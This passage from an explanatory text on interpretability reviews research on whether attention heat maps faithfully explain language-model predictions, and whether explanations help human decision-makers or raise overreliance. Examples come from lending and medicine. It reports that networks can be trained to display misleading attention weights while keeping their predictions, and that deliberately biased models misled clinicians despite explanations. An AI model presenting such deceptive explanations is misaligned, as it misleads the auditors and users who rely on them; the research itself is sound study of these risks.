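Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention at all, by training versions that gave every word the same weight. Equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data, but by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts. One of these was the hockey and baseball set, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest agreement. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news sets because a network that hardly needs its attention weights is a poor test of whether they explain its predictions.

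Next they trained the same network eight more times from different random starting points to see how much the weights varied by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable. The weights were surprisingly stable for short sentences from film reviews.

They also copied the weights into a simpler network that saw each word without its context and had to use the weights it was given. If the original weights were arbitrary, they should have been no help. These are the F1 scores:

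| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from a rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights worked better than those the simpler network learned itself, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that those words produced the original network's prediction, because a word can be good evidence of diabetes without having much effect on a particular network's prediction.

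The rival networks in the last row were complete models that closely imitated the original's predictions but used different attention weights. In the best examples, their predictions differed from the original's by an average of 0.014 to 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network can therefore be trained to show misleading attention weights. But the rivals' weights could not be made to differ from the original's as much as Jain and Wallace had managed by treating each text separately, and they usually did not guide the simpler network well.

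### What the two sides meant by "explanation"

The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the prediction. If two very different heat maps fit the same prediction, neither can be the one true explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention might provide an explanation, even if not the only one. They added that people who want a plausible explanation need evidence from human readers, which neither team collected. But they agreed that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

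In recurrent networks, attention weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance, although the weights a network learns are not arbitrary. A heat map of the weights is not enough on its own to establish why the network made a prediction.

The weights are probably also more useful for some tasks than for others. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Vashishth and colleagues used several language tasks to investigate why earlier studies disagreed, and concluded that attention weights correlated with measures of importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides in the original debate relied mainly on experiments, so their results may not apply to other kinds of network.

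A lender needs a faithful explanation for a refusal letter, so a heat map that merely looks sensible is not enough.

### Removing the items with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the model had processed the words before that layer.

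To remove an item, they set its weight to 0 and scaled up the other weights to add up to 1. In the earlier example, "never missed payments", the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Removing "never" would change them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

Researchers trained models to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in one group of models, which gave weights to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the data set. Repetition in the text may be part of the reason. If several sentences in a question are clearly about sport, the model can lose any one of them and still choose the right topic.

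Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed. If a ranking puts the most important items first, the decision should change after only a few removals. They compared four removal orders: highest attention weight first, highest gradient first, highest product of the two first, and random.

Removing items in order of attention weight usually changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but ordering them by gradient worked better still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many cases as the attention order. Even the better orders often required removing a large share of the items. When a model weights single words, that can mean removing hundreds of them, which is far too many for a useful explanation.

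Attention did much better in models without earlier mixing, where it was about as good as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's results for their simple network. After mixing, a weight on "payments" is partly a weight on the words around it.

These experiments covered only text classification and the last attention layer. Serrano and Smith noted that other forms of attention, including the kind in transformers, might behave differently.

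### Why the most attended word can contribute least

A word's contribution depends on the size of its value vector as well as on its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured

contribution = weight × size of the transformed value vector

"Transformed" means that they measured the vector in the form in which the head adds it to its output. Suppose the three vectors in "never missed payments" have sizes of 0.1, 1 and 1:

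| Word | Weight | Size of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| missed | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| payments | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |

The word with the largest attention weight contributes least. In a heat map of the weights, "never" would be almost three times as dark as "missed", although "missed" contributes more than three times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the markers that separate passages, but their vectors are small. For the separator, weight and vector size had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled out. BERT also gives common words smaller vectors than rare ones, while its weights hardly depend on how common a word is. A heat map of the weights would therefore not show that common words such as "the" have less influence.

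Including vector size also improved the word alignments extracted from a German-to-English translation model. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with vector size included. Both figures come from matching each German word to the English word the model had just read. Matching it to the English word the model was about to write raised the error rates to 47.7% and 41.4%. The choice of English word made more difference than including vector size, so the analyst also needs to know which word a row of the heat map refers to.

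The size of a vector's contribution doesn't fully determine its effect on the prediction either. Two large contributions in opposite directions can cancel out, and a large contribution to one head's output may have little effect on the final prediction after all the other heads and layers. The later BERT study that put the share from other positions at about 19% dealt with part of this problem by including the residual path and normalisation.

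### Weights that are not unique

Different weights can also give the same output, a problem that Brunner and colleagues' "effective attention" addresses. If "missed" and "payments" have identical vectors, for example, swapping their weights changes which word the heat map shows as more important, but it doesn't change the output or anything the network later computes from it.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against using attention weights as explanations are incorrect. They isolate the components of the weights that affect the output, which they call efficient attention. They report that these components have a causal role in predicting the output on language tasks that need context. This is a reason to filter the weights before displaying them, but it doesn't justify using the raw heat map as an explanation, because the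 raw map still includes the components that have no effect.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, most of the attention weight goes to a position with almost no meaning, which researchers call an attention sink. It is usually the first position, where many models have a marker for the beginning of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of Llama 3.1 405B's attention went to this marker in a typical prompt. About 80% of the model's heads gave the first position an average weight of more than 0.3.

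One cause is that the weights have to add up to 1 even when no position has useful information for the head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that models learn to put the unused weight on the first position because it is always there. It is also the only position that all the others can attend to, because they all come after it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that the first position never receives information from other positions through attention, which makes it a stable place to put unused weight.

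Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop a deep network from mixing its words together until they are hard to distinguish. To test this, they made a small change to a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as replacing "greatest" with "best". This affected the vectors at other positions much more when the beginning marker was removed. They also examined a head that responds when the previous character is an apostrophe and otherwise gives its weight to the marker. The marker had the smallest value vector, so the head added almost nothing to the output when there was no apostrophe.

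A sink can distort a heat map even if the analyst hides it. Suppose we add a beginning marker with a score of 4 to our example, where the three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Position | Weight | Weight after hiding the marker and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning marker | 0.831 | – |
| never | 0.112 | 0.665 |
| missed | 0.041 | 0.245 |
| payments | 0.015 | 0.090 |

The rescaled map makes the head look strongly focused on "never", although most of the head's weight is on the marker. An analyst who hides the marker should at least report how much weight it had.

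According to *BOS Summary* (2026), models that process both images and text have similar sinks, putting large weights on image patches that contain little information. A doctor could mistake one of these patches for a suspicious area. *BOS Summary* also cites recent work arguing that sinks hold information about the whole input and influence what the model writes. If so, an analyst can't treat them as empty.

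Some designers are trying to get rid of attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites a paper on gated attention whose title includes the phrase "attention-sink-free". A gate is a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output, so the head can add nothing without a sink. A heat map of the weights doesn't show the gate, so a word could have a weight of 0.9 and still hardly affect the output because the head's gate was nearly closed.

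### Learning which heads to trust

*Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers care whether attention is faithful when other measures of importance already exist. One good answer is that attention weights take much less computation to obtain than removal tests.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used removal tests to find out which heads are informative. Their method, AT2, gives a passage the score

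score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₕaₕ

where a₁ is the weight that the first head gives the passage, averaged over the words of the model's statement, and h is the number of heads. The coefficient θ₁ says how far to rely on that head. To learn the coefficients, the program removes random parts of many texts and looks for values that best predict the change in the probability of the original statement. ContextCite fits a new formula for each statement, but AT2 learns one set of coefficients for the whole model.

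Here is an invented example with two heads. The model has written that an applicant has a history of arrears, and the learned coefficients are 4 and 0.2:

| Sentence in the file | Head 1 | Head 2 | Simple average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She missed a payment in May" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 2.01 |
| "Thank you for your time" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.32 |

The average ranks the polite ending first because the second head gives it a large weight for some unrelated reason, whereas AT2 mostly ignores that head.

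Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and questions about supplied texts. They also tested it on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, to find which parts of the model's written reasoning influenced its final answer. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that run many removal tests for every statement. It remained accurate for Phi-3.5-mini, where a simple average of the heads did badly. Training AT2 on general examples worked about as well as training it on examples of the task itself.

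Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a statement took less than half the time of a single run. The older methods needed at least 32 runs per statement for similar accuracy, so AT2 needs less computation overall after about 2,000 statements. A lender that checks a few letters a year is better off running the removal tests, but one that checks thousands could save a lot of computing time with AT2.

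AT2 has two limits that matter to an auditor. Like ContextCite, it can't represent passages that matter only in combination. The researchers also trained and judged it by the effects of removing text, so its success shows that attention weights can help to predict those effects, but not that an ordinary heat map is faithful.

### Testing what a heat map suggests

An analyst should treat a heat map as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input. Suppose a lender uses an open language model to estimate risk from applicants' letters, and the heat map for one letter highlights "I moved house in March". The auditor can test whether the move mattered in four steps:

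1. She replaces the sentence with a similar one, such as "I painted the house in March", and reruns the model.
2. She looks for other mentions of the move, such as "my new address", and changes those as well. Otherwise the model could still get the same information from them.
3. She makes similar changes to several sentences with little shading.
4. She compares the changes in risk.

If removing the move from the letter lowers the predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.25, and the other changes alter it by 0.01 or less, the heat map has helped her find something that affects the prediction. If the risk stays at 0.40, the move probably didn't matter in this letter, even if the heat map shades it darkly.

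The third step is necessary because light shading is not evidence that a sentence is unimportant. In "never missed payments", an early layer may have moved the meaning of "never" into the vectors for the other two words. A later layer could then give "never" almost no weight, even though deleting it from the letter would turn a good payment record into a bad one. Changing the letter tests every route through the network at once, so the auditor should base her report on the change in risk and use the heat map only to decide what to test first.

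## Testing whether an explanation helps its users

An auditor can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input and rerunning the model, but the lender has to watch people use the explanation to find out whether it helps them. The lender's specification already names the user, the question and the decision, so the lender can turn these into a scored task.

Researchers seldom test whether an explanation helps its users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database but identified only 128 (0.7%) that had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably much higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study". They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300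 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had tested with users.

Many of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. In *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems*, for example, 15 people rated four ways of explaining a language model from 1 to 5. Attention displays came last, with about 3 for clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. Ratings like these measure plausibility, but they don't show whether people can do anything better with the explanation than without it.

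### Three tasks

| Task | How to score it | Whose need it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the model will do | Compare the person's guess with the model's output | An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision |
| Notice when the model is wrong | Count the wrong predictions she flags, and the right ones she flags by mistake | A developer looking for faults |
| Decide well with the model's help | Compare her final decision with what really happened | A credit officer who can overrule the model |

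Success at one task is poor evidence of success at another. A credit officer who can predict the model's outputs perfectly may still follow them when they are wrong.

The lender's prediction test should also include about as many refusals as grants. Otherwise, someone who has learned nothing could match the model 95% of the time by always guessing "grant", just as the surrogate rule "grant everyone" did.

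The other two tasks need cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but all the advice in the study was correct, so the best strategy was to follow it blindly. The lender could use loans it made before introducing the model, because it knows how they turned out, including the ones the model would have refused.

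### Four groups to compare

The lender should assign people to groups at random and give every group the same cases.

| Group | What it is for |
|---|---|
| No advice | Shows how well people do alone |
| Advice alone | Shows what the advice adds |
| Advice with an explanation | Shows what the explanation adds to the advice |
| Advice with a meaningless explanation | Shows whether the explanation's content matters |

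A meaningless explanation looks like a real one but is unrelated to the case. For example, the lender could copy the reasons from another applicant's file. If these reasons improve decisions as much as the real ones, the officers are responding to the presence of a reason and not to its content.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses without knowing that the explanations they saw were faulty. To create these explanations, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts checked that the results didn't match any rare but plausible medical situation. The test had only 10 cases, so it could detect only a large effect. A lender should run such a test only on past cases, so that a faulty explanation can't harm a real applicant.

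Leaving out a group makes the result harder to interpret, as in the wolf and husky study.

### How accuracy and overreliance can rise together

Overreliance means following the model's advice when the advice is wrong. Suppose credit officers judge 100 past cases, and the model is right on 80 of them. With advice alone, they accept 68 of the right predictions and 9 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 76 and 13. Then

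correct decisions = right predictions accepted + wrong predictions rejected

overreliance = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct decisions | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 68 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 68 + 11 = 79 | 45% |
| Advice with explanations | 76 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 76 + 7 = 83 | 65% |

This assumes that rejecting a right prediction is always an error and that rejecting a wrong one always leads to the right decision. Both are true when an officer can only grant or refuse. With more options, the officer might reject a wrong prediction and choose another wrong option.

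The explanations raise the officers' accuracy by 4 points, to above the 80% they would score by accepting every prediction. But the officers become worse at telling good advice from bad. With advice alone, they accept 85% of correct predictions and 45% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. With explanations, they accept 95% and 65%, a gap of 30 points. The explanations mostly make them agree with the model more often, which improves their score because the model is usually right.

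The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the model is. If its accuracy is p and the officers' acceptance rates stay the same, the explanations change the officers' accuracy by

0.10p − 0.20(1 − p)

This is 4 points when p is 80%, zero when p is two thirds, and −2 points when p is 60%. If a recession made the model less accurate, an explanation that used to help could start to do harm. Even at 80%, the officers reject 8 fewer right predictions but accept 4 more wrong ones, so the explanation harms the lender if accepting a wrong prediction costs more than twice as much as rejecting a right one.

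The lender also has to allow for chance. As with repeated runs of the same prompt, 50 officers who each judge 20 wrong predictions don't provide 1,000 independent results, so the lender should work out a rate of overreliance for each officer and compare the averages. With n officers in each group, the difference between two groups has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × s × √(2 / n)

where s is the standard deviation of the officers' rates. If s is 20 points, the margin is about 8 points with 50 officers per group and 18 points with 10. A rise from 45% to 65% would be clear in the larger trial but only just detectable in the smaller one.

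### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works catch more of its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

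In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model. The two-feature group also said they were slightly more confident in the model, so a lender that only asked its officers how much they trusted it would have wrongly expected them to follow it more closely.

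The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed its cause. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Two later experiments support this. In one, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than people with a clear model had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared.

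The participants were members of the public, and the finding about mistakes relies heavily on one invented apartment. The results were mixed for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The experiments still suggest a cheap change for the lender to try, flagging unusual applications on the officer's screen instead of relying on the formula to reveal them.

### What makes an explanation slow to read

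A readable explanation can still take a long time to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the length and wording of rule sets to find out what slows people down. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and met their other criteria.

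| Change to the rules | Effect on the time to answer |
|---|---|
| Adding newly defined concepts | Up to about 20 seconds longer |
| Adding lines or lengthening them | Up to about 10 seconds longer |
| Repeating the same conditions in more rules | A few seconds at most, with no consistent pattern |

People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named a concept and defined it on a separate line than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. The researchers had expected names to help. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

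People made more mistakes when asked whether changing one fact would change the system's recommendation than when asked to predict the recommendation. A refused applicant faces this harder kind of question if she has to work out what would reverse the decision, which is another reason for the lender to state the change in its letter.

### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when a model's advice came with an explanation. But the model in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the two together 74.6% and the model alone 87.0%, so the best policy there was to use the model without people.

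Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. For beer reviews, the results were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
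| People shown the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People also shown the words that most influenced the answer | 88% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't help any more than showing the model's confidence alone. The other two tasks had the same pattern. Replacing the automatic highlights with human-chosen ones made no significant difference for either kind of review, so the quality of the highlights was probably not the main problem.

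On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that people learned to rely on the model less there because its mistakes were easy to see.

Technical training doesn't necessarily protect people from overreliance. Bansal and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much, although that evidence came from ratings of trust, not the accuracy of decisions.

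Clinicians can make the same mistake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

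Patient Safety Learning's summary of the results, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy was 11.3 points below the baseline when they saw a deliberately biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it overstates what the explanations added.

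The explanations did show what was wrong with the biased models. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Such faults are much harder to recognise than a model's reliance on the snow behind a wolf.

Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias. The surgeons were right on 82.5% of brain scans without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

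### Making people think first

People may accept wrong advice because they never examine the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways to make people think before accepting advice. Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a replacement. A simulated model identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave explained suggestions. On the questions where it was wrong, people did as follows:

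| Design | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | – |
| Explained advice shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Explained advice after a prompt to think | 27% | 48% |

Prompting people to think first reduced overreliance, but when the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no advice. Overall accuracy was 57% with the prompts and 56% without, so people who rejected more wrong advice presumably also used less of the right advice. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment is evidence about when to show advice, not about what explanations add.

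People also liked the most effective designs least. Those who rated a design highly for trust and preference tended to do worse when the model was wrong. A lender that let its officers vote on a screen might therefore choose the one that led to the most overreliance. The overall benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a lender should check that a new design doesn't help only some of its staff.

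### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations can reduce overreliance when checking them is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn. Explanations reduced it in some of these conditions. Vasconcelos concludes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so overreliance is partly a choice.

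Marking a route through a maze helps users because they can check whether it hits a wall much faster than they can find a route themselves. Highlighting words in a beer review saves less work, since users still have to read the rest to know whether the reviewer changed his mind.

If an explanation includes "missed payment on 3 May" with a link to the bank record, the credit officer can see within seconds if the record belongs to someone else with the same name. A statement that the missed payment contributed 0.285 to the risk may be faithful to the model, but it gives her nothing to verify. No explanation lets her check on the day whether the applicant will default. The lender should therefore expect explanations to help her catch factual errors more than forecasting errors, and should include both kinds of error in its test.

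### What the experiments show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as

g = difference between two average scores / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. In other words, AI usually helped people, but on average it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. The results varied widely, though, and there were too few experiments to tell whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others.

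It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One team used the same design and an equally accurate AI on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
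| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, training credit officers to assess loans might reduce overreliance more than a better explanation would.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers and shows a similar pattern. People with AI help scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help scored 0.35 lower than people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

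This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation did show larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Explanations would also produce larger gains if they only made people agree more often with an AI that outperformed them, as in the example of the 100 loans.

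Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results in both comparisons. The lender could test this by adding a fifth group to its trial, in which the model estimates the risk while the credit officer checks disputed records and phones applicants about recent changes in their income.
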